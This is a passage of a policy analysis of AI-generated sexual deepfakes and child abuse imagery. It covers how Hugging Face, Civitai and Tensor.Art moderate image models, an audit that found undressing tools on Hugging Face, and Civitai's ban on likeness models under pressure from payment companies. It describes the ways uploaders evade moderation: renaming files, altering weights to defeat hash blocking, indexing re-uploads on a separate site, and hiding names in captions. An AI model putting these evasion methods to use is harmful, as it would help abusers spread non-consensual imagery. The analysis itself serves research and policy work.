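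Under-18s in Britain can use a service called Report Remove to have sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports that included images the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves say* (2026). Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 involved illegal images. Some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software instead of AI.

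Such records miss most victims. In Thorn's 2025 research, 62% of young people who weren't victims said they would tell a parent if they became one, but only 34% of victims had done so. Cases that become public often involve ready-made apps. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 said they were victims of nudify apps, and 11 boys had helped make or share the images.

### What share can anyone attribute to hobbyists?

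No one can reliably say what percentage of abuse depends on hobbyist models, partly because the answer depends on how abuse is counted. If every sexualised picture counts equally, the pictures Grok produced in 11 days outweigh everything in the IWF's records. But a few thousand videos of child abuse, many of them probably made on home computers, could outweigh millions of bikini pictures if severity matters more.

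Hobbyists probably contribute most to CSAM on the dark web and to sexual images of celebrities, for whom many adapters already exist. They probably contribute less to fake nudes of private people, because an abuser can upload one photograph to a ready-made service. But that service may use hobbyists' code or models, so their contribution could be larger than it appears. Hobbyists contributed little or nothing to the Grok episode.

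The largest gap in the evidence is local use. Someone who runs a model at home and keeps the pictures leaves no record that researchers can count. AI Forensics has logged some requests to models on a hosting site, but people who use those models in public may differ from people who take care to hide. The IWF can't see what offenders exchange through encrypted networks, and offenders can delete the metadata that would identify a picture's model.

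Police could fill part of this gap. When they seize an offender's computer, they can check which models and adapters are on it, and perhaps where the files came from. If they published totals from several hundred cases, researchers could estimate how many offenders used files from sites such as Civitai, how many used adapters from criminal forums, and how many used neither. Hugh Nelson, convicted in Britain in 2024, turned ordinary photographs of children into abuse images with an AI function in a 3D graphics program, according to the IWF. Offenders the police catch may be less careful than the rest, but their computers would still be better evidence than forum posts.

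Governments that ban nudify services could require the operators to disclose which models they use. Better access to social media data would help researchers measure the services' audience. X refused AlgorithmWatch's request for such data in 2025, and later that year the European Commission fined X €120 million for several offences, including failing to give researchers access to public data.

Surveys could also ask people who have made deepfakes which tools they used, but the samples would have to be much larger. If 2% of teenagers have made one, researchers would need to survey about 10,000 teenagers to find 200 who have. Thorn's latest survey probably included about 13 people who had made one.

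## What do hosting sites forbid, and how well do they enforce it?

Hugging Face and Civitai both forbid sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but they enforce these bans inconsistently, partly because they do too little and partly because a model is harder to moderate than a photograph or a post.

A model can contain harmful content, because it sometimes memorises pictures or text from its training data and can reproduce them. It is also a tool with many uses, which Gorwa and Veale think makes models one of the trickiest things platforms have had to govern. Most of the harm appears only when someone runs the model, so a moderator has to guess which pictures people will ask for, out of the millions it could make.

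A model can also do more harm than a single picture, because someone could connect it to an automated system that keeps making and posting abusive images. Gorwa and Veale add that a general-purpose model can be enough for this. Banning only models made for abuse would therefore miss part of the problem, but banning every model capable of abuse would mean deleting most good image models. Hugging Face and Civitai have chosen different policies between these two extremes.

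### What the rules say

Hugging Face forbids sexual content created "without explicit consent" or used for harassment or bullying, according to WIRED. It doesn't forbid pornography as such, and creators can tag their work as "not safe for work" (NSFW).

The rule covers sexual content, not likenesses in general, so it leaves the same loophole as Civitai's old rules did. An adapter trained to reproduce an actress's likeness doesn't clearly break the rule if its page shows only ordinary portraits, even if she never agreed to it and most people download it to make pornography.

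Civitai closed the loophole on its own site in May 2025 by banning all models of identifiable real people, sexual or not. The Oxford Internet Institute welcomed the decision and expected Civitai to remove all of the roughly 35,000 models the institute's researchers had counted. Moderators no longer have to guess how people will use a likeness model, though they still have to recognise that it depicts someone real. The ban also covers models used for birthday cards and film parodies. Civitai still allows mature images of invented adults and runs its second site for them.

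Hugging Face, Civitai and Tensor.Art all forbid sexual content involving minors. Consent is irrelevant to this rule, but moderators still have to judge age. That is easy when a page shows a small child and much harder with cartoons, because many adult anime characters look young. Wang and colleagues' survey showed that the rules haven't kept models for making sexual content involving minors off hosting sites.

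Rules about what people may generate probably matter most on Tensor.Art, because its users mostly seem to run models on the site, where the company can check both the prompt and the picture. Many people on Hugging Face and Civitai download models instead, so moderators there have to work out in advance what a model might do.

### How sites look for violations

The cheapest way for a site to find forbidden models is to wait for users to report them. Reporting works best when victims can see what harmed them, as with an abusive post on social media. Someone whose classmate has made a fake nude of her sees the picture, but she probably doesn't know which model made it or where the classmate got the model. An actress is unlikely to search model-sharing sites for models of herself.

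Journalists have therefore done some of the reporting. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described models on Hugging Face for making sexual images of teenage celebrities. Hugging Face removed some, but not all, of the models after Transformer sent it their addresses.

A site can also search titles, descriptions and tags for suspicious words. This takes almost no effort, but uploaders choose the words and can avoid suspicious ones. Tags also help people find what the site is trying to prevent. When Bouchaud and Semenzin searched Hugging Face for demonstrations tagged NSFW, the results included tools for undressing people in photographs. If the site removed everything with an incriminating tag, uploaders would stop using those tags. The tools would then be harder for beginners to find, but also harder for moderators.

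Example images are better evidence than tags because they show what a model can do, but uploaders choose both. Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project told WIRED that dozens of models on Hugging Face still named real people. The examples he described showed celebrities in skimpy clothes but not topless. He thinks uploaders have realised that anything more explicit might attract moderators, so the models' purpose is now "more implied than overt".

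Once a site has removed a model, it can use the file's hash to block exact copies, and this rarely blocks a legitimate file. But hash blocking is as easy to evade with models as with guides. Changing one of a model's millions of numbers gives the file a new hash without visibly changing the pictures it makes.

Systems that recognise known abuse photographs cope better with small changes because they use a kind of hash that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. A site could do something similar for models by comparing their weights and treating two adapters as copies if almost all the weights match. This would catch a lightly altered copy, but not a new adapter trained on the same photographs, because training again produces different weights.

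Gated access means that users have to accept conditions, or ask permission, before they can download a file. Gorwa and Veale list access restrictions among hosting companies' main practices, along with licences, automated moderation and writing policy in public. A gate makes sense for a research model with a few hundred legitimate users, if somebody checks who they are. It does little if users only have to click "accept", because a criminal can do that as easily as anyone else. Stokel-Walker found an uncensored version of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face behind conditions of this kind. Gates can also hinder outside scrutiny. Bouchaud and Semenzin left private and gated Spaces out of their audit, so it can't show whether those are better or worse than the public ones.

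### Testing a model without making the images

The most direct way to find out what a model does is to run it. This is fairly simple when testing for sexual images of adults, though the tester has to decide how many prompts to try before concluding that a model is safe. Testing for CSAM is legally risky, because confirming that a model can produce it means creating an illegal image.

A test can also fail because some adapters respond mainly to an unusual word that the maker chose. A tester who doesn't know that word may find nothing with ordinary prompts.

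Researchers at the University of Bristol proposed a way around both problems in *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026). They want to determine whether someone fine-tuned a model on abuse images without producing any images themselves. Their framework combines several kinds of evidence:

- embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents words or pictures
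- the trajectory, or series of steps, that a model follows from noise towards a picture
- the weights
- an encoding of the neural network itself

Combining them could help because someone who disguises the prompts may still leave traces elsewhere. Mai and colleagues' method serves a similar purpose by classifying an adapter from how a model responds to random noise.

The Bristol framework is still a proposal. The researchers left controlled experiments to future work, so nobody knows how often it would miss an abusive adapter or flag a harmless one. On a large site, even a low rate of false alarms would be a problem. Suppose a site hosts 300,000 harmless adapters and 300 abusive ones, and a detector catches every abusive one but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Of the 3,300 adapters flagged, 3,000 would be harmless. The site couldn't fairly delete them all automatically, and its moderators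 couldn't check them by generating images, for the legal reason given earlier. They would have to look at each adapter's page, the uploader's other work and any captions in the file.

If a site runs the models itself, it can check each request and each picture instead of predicting what a file might do. Filters that do this also make mistakes. When OctoML added one for Civitai's users in 2023, a Discord post quoted by 404 Media called it "very conservative" and warned that it would probably block perfectly safe images. The post advised users to complain directly to OctoML if they thought the filter had blocked them unfairly. Someone whose image is wrongly blocked can try again with different words, so they lose much less than a hobbyist whose model is deleted by mistake.

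### The AI Forensics audit

The best evidence of how enforcement works in practice is AI Forensics' three-part audit of Hugging Face, published on 28 July 2026.

In the first part, Bouchaud and Semenzin reviewed the code of popular Spaces and found that only 3% checked their outputs and none checked inputs. The review covered nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter from Senator Maggie Hassan (2026), the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee. About 15 therefore had a filter, typically the one that comes with Stable Diffusion.

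Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reported that only 3% of the tools had any moderation at all, which slightly overstates the finding. The researchers counted filters that developers had written into the code of their Spaces. They didn't measure how often Hugging Face removes content that breaks its rules, and some of the models behind the other Spaces might have refused sexual requests without a separate filter.

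The researchers next tested whether the models could undress people, since missing filters would matter less if they couldn't. They identified the models behind the image-editing Spaces that ranked highest in Hugging Face's own search. They gave each model a picture of a clothed woman, which was AI-generated to avoid harming anyone, and the same plain, six-word instruction to make her topless. They made no attempt to bypass safeguards. Seven of the top nine models produced a topless image.

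Nine models are too few to estimate what share would comply across the whole site, and they weren't a random sample. As TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) points out, the test doesn't show that every model on Hugging Face is unsafe. But visitors are most likely to find the highest-ranked Spaces, so these nine matter more than nine random ones. The test probably understates how many of the nine would comply, because it used a single instruction and the other two models might have complied with different wording.

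For the third part, the researchers studied what people ask for by setting up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded every request but returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 requests in 33 languages, after removing duplicates. The model Gemma 4 sorted the requests, and they checked some of its decisions by hand. The numbers in the last column below are calculated from the percentages they published.

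| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Sexualising the person in the user's picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Sexual and targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Women made up 95% of the people whom users wanted to undress or otherwise sexualise. The non-sexual requests were mundane, such as removing a background or restoring an old picture. Only 3.6% of requests involved recognisable people, which fits the evidence from 4chan that editing models have made it much easier to target people who aren't famous.

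The percentages are shares of requests, not of people. To protect users' privacy, the researchers didn't record accounts or internet addresses, so they couldn't tell whether one user had sent dozens of the requests. The error message may have led to repeat requests, because people often reword a request that fails and try again, and removing duplicates wouldn't necessarily catch the reworded versions. The researchers also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people and how many were AI-generated. Some users may have been editing pictures of themselves.

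Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they didn't advertise their Spaces for sexual use, as some other Spaces do. But the true share could also be lower, because a new and unknown Space may attract an unusually large share of sexual requests. Almost any photo app can remove a background, while someone who wants to undress a neighbour in a photo may have to search for a tool that allows it. A week of requests to a few Spaces isn't enough to show whether the 73% is too low or too high.

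Still, the conclusion would hold even if the true figure were half as high. More than a third of requests to ordinary-looking editing tools would be sexual, and most of those would break Hugging Face's rules unless the person in the picture had agreed.

The researchers also found text on Hugging Face that compared undressing services by price and by how well they preserved a person's face. Moderators can tell what such a page is for by reading it, without running anything, so the difficulty of moderating models doesn't excuse missing it. WIRED found several pages promoting nudify services. Some disappeared after it contacted the company, though it couldn't tell whether its inquiry was the reason.

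### Could Hugging Face check its Spaces?

WIRED initially reported that Hugging Face hadn't answered its questions, but the company seems to have replied soon afterwards, because two days later Hassan cited WIRED's report for two statements by the company. Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of editing tools used safeguards, and said it was working on this. It also said it wasn't technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

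Others have defended Hugging Face by arguing that a Space can run whatever code its author writes. One Space may take a photograph and an instruction, while another takes a sketch and three sliders, so a filter that worked for the first might miss the request in the second. Bouchaud disagrees, and told WIRED that the company could easily filter these systems' inputs and outputs.

In August 2026, AI Forensics built a prototype that tests Spaces automatically. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, explain that looking for nudity isn't enough, because people can make sexual images with AI consensually. The test also has to check whether the person in the original photograph is still recognisable in the result. Open-source programs such as ArcFace can do this by turning each face into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar faces. If u is the list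 for the original face and v is the list for the new one, a standard measure of how alike they are is

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and usually close to 0 for unrelated people. A second program checks whether the picture is sexual. If a Space produces a sexual picture with a high similarity, then it can undress the person in a photograph.

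The test needs a similarity threshold, and Bouchaud and Faddoul admit that any choice is arbitrary. If the threshold is too low, the test will mistake strangers for the original person, and if it is too high, it will miss victims whose faces the model has slightly distorted. Nudity detectors also miss some abuse, because some users in the experiment wanted degrading pictures of clothed women. The test can't detect a Space that makes sexual images of a celebrity without an input photograph, because there is nothing to compare the result with. For these cases, Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest adding a program that recognises celebrities.

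Bouchaud and Faddoul answer the objection about arbitrary code by pointing out that most popular Spaces aren't so varied. Of the 55 top-trending editing Spaces, 83% (about 46) used Gradio, a free toolkit for building AI demonstrations. Other programs can operate almost any Gradio app automatically, so nobody has to click through each one. The prototype found multiple Spaces that could undress people, though they don't report how many it tested or how often it was wrong.

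This is good evidence that Hugging Face could test most of its popular editing Spaces, but testing them wouldn't filter every request. An author could change the code after a Space passed, so the site would need to repeat the test. The company may be right that it can't filter everything, but it could improve on 3% without doing so, and the most popular Spaces are the obvious place to start.

It is less clear what Hugging Face should do with a Space that fails. The test measures what a Space can do, not what it is for, and most of the leading editing models would fail. Deleting them all would take away tools that many people use to restore old photographs. Requiring their developers to add a filter seems more reasonable. A filter would block some legitimate edits, such as a woman's edits to nude photographs of herself, because no program can determine from a picture whether its subject agreed.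 This drawback is real but small, since she could still download the model and run it at home. An abuser could do the same, but that takes more effort than visiting a web page.

TechRepublic notes that the platform, the publisher of a model, the developer of an app and the company that runs it may all be different. This makes it easy for each of them to leave safety to another. Stan writes that the AI industry treats Hugging Face as "neutral plumbing", which is fair when it only stores a file but much less so when its own computers run tools that make fake nude images of people. Bouchaud and Semenzin report that Hugging Face hosted and powered some of these tools.

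### Questions from politicians, and later removals

Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, on 30 July 2026. She asked how the company reviewed Spaces before they became public, how it identified prompts that broke its rules, whether it had ever tried to filter prompts or outputs, and how a victim could report a tool on the site. Perhaps most usefully, she asked how many Spaces Hugging Face had identified as capable of making non-consensual intimate imagery, and how many it had removed. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the company finds most violations itself or mainly acts on the ones that journalists send it. Hassan set a deadline of 20 August, but the company doesn't appear to have published an answer.

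According to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026), France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service that receives reports of illegal content online. None of the three seems to have announced a decision.

Hugging Face has been inconsistent in removing models, both before and since the audit. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that in 2025 the site was hosting over 5,000 likeness models that users had re-uploaded after Civitai banned them. In June 2026, almost a year after its report on teenage celebrities, Transformer found more than a dozen tools on Hugging Face for making sexual deepfakes of prominent politicians. The site has also been inconsistent in removing models that imitate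 the voices of Xi Jinping and Joe Biden. In October 2026, it took down an uncensored language model that its maker had marketed for hacking, but left similar ones online.

Uploaders can't learn where the limits are if a site treats two similar models differently without explaining why. Some inconsistency is inevitable on a site with millions of models, and removing one bad file is still useful. Hugging Face had only a small staff and no relevant content policy when it dealt with GPT-4chan in 2022. It now has a written policy, and Stokel-Walker reports that Nvidia has bought the company, so lack of money should no longer be much of an obstacle to enforcement.

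## What happened when Civitai banned models of real people?

In May 2025, Civitai banned all models of identifiable real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. By July, users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of these to Hugging Face. The ban followed months of pressure from payment companies, although Civitai said the companies objected mainly to pornography in general.

### The rules before the ban

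Civitai's old rules forbade sexual images of real people but allowed models that could make them. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes how easily people got around the rule against such images. Members of online groups devoted to non-consensual pornography explained how to combine models of real people with pornographic models, and linked directly to the files on Civitai. Their targets included YouTubers, Twitch streamers and barely known Instagram users.

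Civitai had more control over images that users generated on the site itself. In December 2023, on the day 404 Media reported on abuse of its image generator, Civitai added two safeguards. One blocked prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual words. The other was an embedding, a small add-on that steers what a model draws. The site loaded it automatically for prompts with mature themes, to push the model away from drawing children.

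404 Media tested the name filter that week and found that it blocked sexual images of two very famous singers but not of some other celebrities. A list of names was unlikely to cover everyone, because Civitai's likeness models eventually depicted more than 8,000 people.

OctoML, the contractor that generated the images, stopped working with Civitai soon afterwards. Civitai quickly announced that it had found a possible replacement and that sexual images might return the next day. Losing one supplier wasn't a big problem, since many companies rent out computers, but losing card payments was much worse.

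### Why payment companies have so much power

When someone pays a website by card, a card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries the payment from the customer's bank to the website's bank. A payment processor connects the website to this system for a fee. The card networks set rules for everyone who uses them, and processors add their own. A website that loses its processor can look for another, but other processors may refuse it for the same reason, and there are only a few major card networks.

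Civitai also has much more to lose than its payment processor. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported in 2023 that the processor Stripe's standard fee was 2.9% of each payment plus 30 cents. At that rate, Stripe would make about 45 cents from each $5 monthly membership Civitai offered at the time, or about $4,450 a month from 10,000 memberships. That is very little for a company then valued at $50 billion, and hardly worth a scandal or a dispute with a card network. Civitai could lose much of its income if Stripe dropped it.

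A payment processor can act against a kind of content by ending a contract, without the legislation a government would need to ban it. The processor doesn't have to prove that the customer broke the law, and the customer has no court-like process for contesting the decision. Visa and Mastercard had already shown this power in 2020, when they stopped handling payments to Pornhub.

At first, nobody used this power against Civitai. Stripe's rules forbade pornography and other adult services, but it processed Civitai's payments in 2023. It also processed payments for a site where paying subscribers could generate sexual images of celebrities by typing their names. Hany Farid, an expert on image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, said that people who wanted to reduce the harm should ask why payment companies supported and profited from such services. Stripe didn't respond to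 404 Media's questions.

Civitai (2025) later told its users that payment processors had ordered it in January 2025 to remove all NSFW content or lose the ability to take payments, and that better moderation would not have been enough. The processors don't seem to have published their own account, but the demand would be consistent with rules like Stripe's, which exclude pornography whether or not the people in it consented.

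Wagner and Cetinic had found that much of Civitai's content was NSFW, so the site could hardly have met that demand without becoming a different site. Some users had already complained in 2023 when OctoML's filter blocked pornography, and one wrote that adult content made the site unique.

### From narrower rules to a full ban

Civitai first tried to satisfy its payment provider with narrower restrictions. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, in spring 2025 the site banned depictions of incest, self-harm, several fetishes, guns pointed at people, and "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis. Most of these rules were unrelated to consent, and they also applied to invented characters. Civitai still allowed models of real people, but made them harder to find and stopped their creators from earning money from them.

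These changes might have reduced the number of new likeness models over time, especially from creators who wanted attention. But they left tens of thousands of existing files available to anyone with a link. The payment provider wasn't satisfied, and the policy ended before anyone could measure its effects.

Civitai's card payment provider cut it off in May. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site would pause card payments from 23 May, after which users could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership. On 22 May, Civitai announced it would remove all models and images of real people.

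Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) explained that the new rule covered celebrities, influencers and private individuals, even in content with the mildest ratings. It also covered fan art of a fictional character if the character had an actor's face, such as Indiana Jones as played by Harrison Ford.

Civitai gave two reasons for the ban. The first was that specialist payment companies would not continue talks without it, and wanted it done that week. The second was the law, as President Trump had just signed the Take It Down Act and the European Union's AI Act has provisions on deepfakes.

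The payment talks seem to explain the timing better than the Take It Down Act does. The Act's removal rule was still a year from taking effect, and the Act covers intimate images, not AI models. But the two reasons aren't entirely separate, because a payment company worried about new laws would have had good reason to demand a ban.

Civitai also said it was working with other companies on ways to verify that a person had agreed to an adapter of their own face, which might allow some likeness models to return. It doesn't appear to have introduced such a system since.

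The ban also failed to bring card payments back quickly. In October 2025, Civitai reported that its main site had operated without ordinary payment processing since May, using gift cards and experimenting with cryptocurrency. The number of users who bought Buzz fell 53%, from about 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Some of these customers probably left because of the new content rules, so the loss of card payments probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Still, the fall helps explain why Civitai had been willing to change its rules within days.

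### What people objected to

Civitai expected many creators to be frustrated, and they had some reason to be, because the ban removed adapters made for film parodies as well as those made for pornography.

Civitai also objected to the power of payment companies, though it had given in to them. In its October post it complained of gatekeepers who could shut down creative work, and said it had tried every high-risk processor that would listen. These processors specialise in businesses others avoid, but they have strict requirements too. Civitai thought open model-sharing made them nervous, however good its safety measures were. This explanation may be partly self-serving, since the company's safety measures had allowed the same loophole for years. But it is reasonable to worry about a few private companies deciding what adults may draw or look at, especially if they decide to remove all sexual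 content, including pictures that harm nobody.

Adult performers had criticised payment companies since at least 2023, because Stripe refused them as customers while it took a share of the money from sites where people made fake pornography, sometimes with models trained on the performers' own work. Mike Stabile of the Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, told 404 Media that nearly a quarter of the adult workers and businesses in its survey had reported a ban from Stripe. He said such bans push performers towards payment services that take a much larger share of their income. The American Civil Liberties Union had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about similar treatment by Mastercard.

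These performers objected to a payment system that excluded consensual sex work but served businesses that profited from images made without consent. Their criticism also applies to the ultimatum that Civitai described. A processor that judges content by whether it is sexual will reject an erotic drawing of an invented adult but accept an adapter of a real actress whose example images show her fully clothed. Civitai's ban on likeness models at least targeted such adapters, even though it came from the same pressure.

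Some of the people who complained had been making the abusive images. Maiberg followed a Telegram channel dedicated to non-consensual AI pornography, where one prolific creator wrote of being really affected by the models' removal. The complaint is evidence that the ban caused abusers some trouble, at least for a few days.

### Saving the files before they disappeared

Civitai let uploaders retrieve their own models for a short time, but other people seem to have lost access almost immediately. Several users in the Telegram channel urged people to download as many models as they could. Others replied that the models were already gone, and Maiberg confirmed this by searching the site.

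By then, some users had already been copying files for weeks. They had started an archive on Discord earlier in May, when Civitai indicated payment pressure would force it to change its rules. At first they wanted to save every model on the site, so not all of them were interested in pornography, or even in real people. The group had just over 100 members when the ban came into force, and one member said many thousands of models could no longer be backed up.

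Advance warning therefore had a large effect on how much users saved. Each time Civitai negotiated with the payment companies, users could see that more restrictions might be coming, and they had time to prepare. Civitai then banned likeness models abruptly in late May, before the archivists had finished. They could presumably have saved far more models with a month's notice, and might have saved very few without any earlier signs of trouble. Sudden removal is unfair to people who lose harmless work, but Civitai lets only the uploader retrieve a file, which deals with much of that problem.

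404 Media reports that at least 50,000 models were deleted, based on Wagner and Cetinic's records. That is far more than the roughly 34,000 likeness models researchers counted on Civitai around the start of 2025. Growth could explain most of the difference, since there would have been about 46,000 by late May if users had kept uploading "Celebrity" models at the December 2024 rate. The rest may be models that uploaders never labelled as depicting a real person. If so, Civitai's moderators must have done more than delete everything with a particular tag.

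### Tensor.Art follows

Tensor.Art, a similar site that still allowed models of celebrities, was an obvious destination for creators who had to leave Civitai. It didn't remain an option for long, and nobody seems to have counted how many likeness models moved there.

In July 2025, less than two months after Civitai's ban, Tensor.Art said it was "temporarily" restricting models, tools and posts that involved pornography or real celebrities. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025) reported that payment processors had pressured Tensor.Art too. Unlike Civitai's ban, the restriction covered pornography of invented people, but it may have been narrower in another way, since a rule about celebrities doesn't clearly protect private people. Later in 2025, Tensor.Art apparently made its main site safe for work and moved adult content to a separate paid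 site, so at least part of the restriction became permanent.

Payment companies can therefore press several competing sites to ban the same kind of model, which no hosting site can do alone. When one site bans a kind of model, its competitors have an incentive to welcome the creators who leave. But competitors that sell memberships or credits by card may soon face the same demand from payment companies. Payment companies have less leverage over a site that doesn't need to charge the people who upload such models, and Hugging Face lets anyone share models for free.

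### How the models reappeared on Hugging Face

The Discord archivists uploaded models to Hugging Face under names such as "LORA" or "Test model", without the subject's name or any revealing pictures. Someone searching the site for an actress wouldn't find the model of her, and a moderator who opened its page would have no obvious reason to remove it. Some archivists also shared a program, stored on Hugging Face, that could transfer models from Civitai in batches.

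The archivists had put the missing information on a separate website they built. Users could search it by a deleted model's name, old Civitai address or file hash, and get a page with the model's name, example images and links to one or more copies on Hugging Face. Civitai had hosted both the files and the pages advertising them. The archivists split these between two sites, so the Hugging Face pages contained almost nothing incriminating and the index site could advertise the models without storing them.

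404 Media's reporter found the copies using a spreadsheet of the deleted models that Wagner and Cetinic provided. It listed each model's name, old address and hash. Civitai uses a standard hash called SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a number with 256 binary digits. So many values are possible that two different files practically never have the same one. The hash also stays the same if someone renames the file, which makes it much more useful for finding copies than a title like "Test model".

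The reporter entered information from the spreadsheet into the archivists' index, followed the links and found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face. That is about a tenth of the 50,000, but the real number of copies was probably higher, for several reasons:

- The index only listed copies that the archivists knew about. If someone had quietly uploaded a deleted model without telling them, the reporter wouldn't have found it.
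- The group was still finding and uploading models when 404 Media published its report, and its Discord server had grown to hundreds of members.
- An adapter that somebody had retrained wouldn't match the old record.
- The search didn't cover copies on people's own computers, or ones they shared in private groups.

The other nine-tenths of the models therefore may not have disappeared, but they had become harder to find. Not all of the 5,000 were equally worrying. Two depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might well have wanted those for satire, but the vast majority depicted female celebrities.

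Civitai's ban also doesn't explain every likeness model on Hugging Face. In July 2025, Transformer found one there for making sexual images in which an actress looked like a teenager. Someone had uploaded it almost five months earlier, well before the ban.

### What Hugging Face did about them

Hugging Face didn't respond to questions from 404 Media, and the models were still online more than a week after 404 Media's report. Transformer then sent the company a list of model addresses. A spokesperson replied that staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and encouraged people to report it. The company removed some of the listed models but left others, including a video model of the same actress.

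Transformer also found that a few accounts had uploaded much of the archive's celebrity pornography. One of them mentioned its connection to the archive on its profile. With so few accounts responsible, banning the busiest ones looked much more promising on Hugging Face than it had on Civitai. But Hugging Face hadn't banned the accounts Transformer identified, and other models from them remained online.

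Hugging Face could have found every exact copy at once, including those missing from the archivists' index, by asking the researchers for their list of hashes and comparing it with the hashes of its own files. These uploaders also had a reason not to alter the files to evade such a check, because people looked models up by their original hashes.

Hugging Face would still have had to decide whether to remove the models it found, because its rules don't forbid likeness models as such. Transformer's examples were easier to judge, since many had explicit file names or were in folders full of pornographic models. The obscure names may have hidden the other models from moderators, but Hugging Face's rules would have allowed many of them even if moderators had recognized them.

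### What remained on Civitai

Old requests for deepfakes, and the responses to them, were still available on Civitai more than six months after the ban, according to a report by MIT Technology Review. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* cited the report in early 2026.

An old bounty can be more harmful than an old forum post. According to Biometric Update, 86% of the deepfake requests in the bounties that Ghosh and colleagues studied involved adapters, so the winning entry was often a reusable likeness model of the kind Civitai had been deleting elsewhere. Bounties have their own section of the site, so a search of ordinary model pages may have missed them. It isn't clear how many were left, or whether Civitai has removed them since.

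Civitai also continued to host sexual models that don't depict anyone real. In December 2025, Kamachee and colleagues described it as one of a few sites that distribute most of the modified versions of Wan and other video models used to make sexual AI videos.

Private people are the hardest for the ban to protect. As Maiberg pointed out, automated systems can't recognise someone who isn't well known. If a man uploads an adapter of his neighbour and calls her an invented character, moderators have little evidence that she is real. Software might detect that the face looks photographic, but so do the faces of many invented people.

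Some of Civitai's recent changes affect how well it can enforce the ban. According to Releasebot, in October 2026 the site stopped checking the captions on training images for adapters and now checks only the trigger word, which users type to make the subject appear. This should still catch someone who uses a celebrity's name as the trigger word, but not someone who chooses a random word and puts the name in the captions.

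In the same month, Civitai began to refuse files that are already live on another creator's page. This rule protects creators from people who copy their work, but it doesn't necessarily stop anyone from re-uploading a banned model, because a deleted model is no longer live. Civitai used hashes to identify all its models, so a similar check could easily block these re-uploads if the site kept the hashes of the files it deleted. The site also has a new appeals form, which should help creators when moderators mistake their invented characters for real people.

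### Two sites and two ways to pay

Civitai eventually got card payments back by separating its pornography from everything else. In August 2025 it launched Civitai Green, at first only a view of the site without adult content. By October, Green had become a separate site with its own version of Buzz, which users could buy by card. Stripe processed the payments, as it had in 2023. The original site kept its adult content and still had no ordinary card payments.

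Civitai also stopped people from using free Buzz, which they earn by being active on the site, to generate NSFW images. It said its payment arrangements required this, and that the change would deter people who used free credits to test harmful prompts against its filters. Users could still spend free Buzz on training adapters because Civitai classed all training as safe for work, even though an adapter trained this way can later produce pornography. Non-members who train on mature images now have to pay with the kind of Buzz the site uses for adult content.

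In April 2026, Civitai limited its main address to safe-for-work content and moved adult content to a second address, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*, which attributes the move largely to pressure from payment processors.

The adult site seems to depend on cryptocurrency. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026) says the site accepts no other form of payment, but Sogni sells a competing service. Civitai's own updates are consistent with the claim, since they mention members who pay by card and a page for depositing cryptocurrency, but they don't specify which site accepts which. The two sites have never been fully separate. When Green became a full site, a membership bought on either one gave its benefits on both, and they still share the same model files.

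In October 2025, Civitai described a plan for software that would let anyone run their own version of the site under their own rules, so that no payment processor or government could shut down every version. The ban on likeness models would then apply only to the versions Civitai ran itself. The plan doesn't seem to have reached that stage.

However, the adult site has begun to relax some of the rules from 2025. In September 2026, Civitai removed that site's ban on sexual content involving mind-altered states, although it still forbids drugs in sexual content and anything non-consensual. The terms of the main site, where people can pay by card, stayed the same. This difference would make sense if some of the restrictions had existed mainly to satisfy payment companies. Civitai doesn't appear to have lifted the ban on models of real people on either site, even though the adult site runs on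 cryptocurrency and has much less to fear from card processors.

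## Do bans and takedowns reduce misuse or move it elsewhere?

Bans and takedowns reduce some misuse and move some elsewhere, but nobody has measured the proportions well. This is partly because people use "displacement" to mean several things, including banned files that survive, uploads that continue on another site, users who move, and abuse that carries on as before. A ban can reduce one of these a lot and barely affect another.

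### Files, uploads, users and harm

The number of surviving files is the hardest to reduce, because one saved copy can supply everyone. A ban may even prompt people to save more copies, as Civitai's did. But many surviving files go unused, so counting them is a poor way to measure use.

New uploads can fall much further, because people who train adapters for attention or tips need a site with an audience. The effect grows over time, because old adapters become less useful as new base models come out.

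The number of users depends heavily on how easily people can find the tools they want. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* describes advertisements for undressing tools that used the names of popular, defunct tools to attract people still searching for them. Those people still wanted an undressing tool but didn't know where else to find one.

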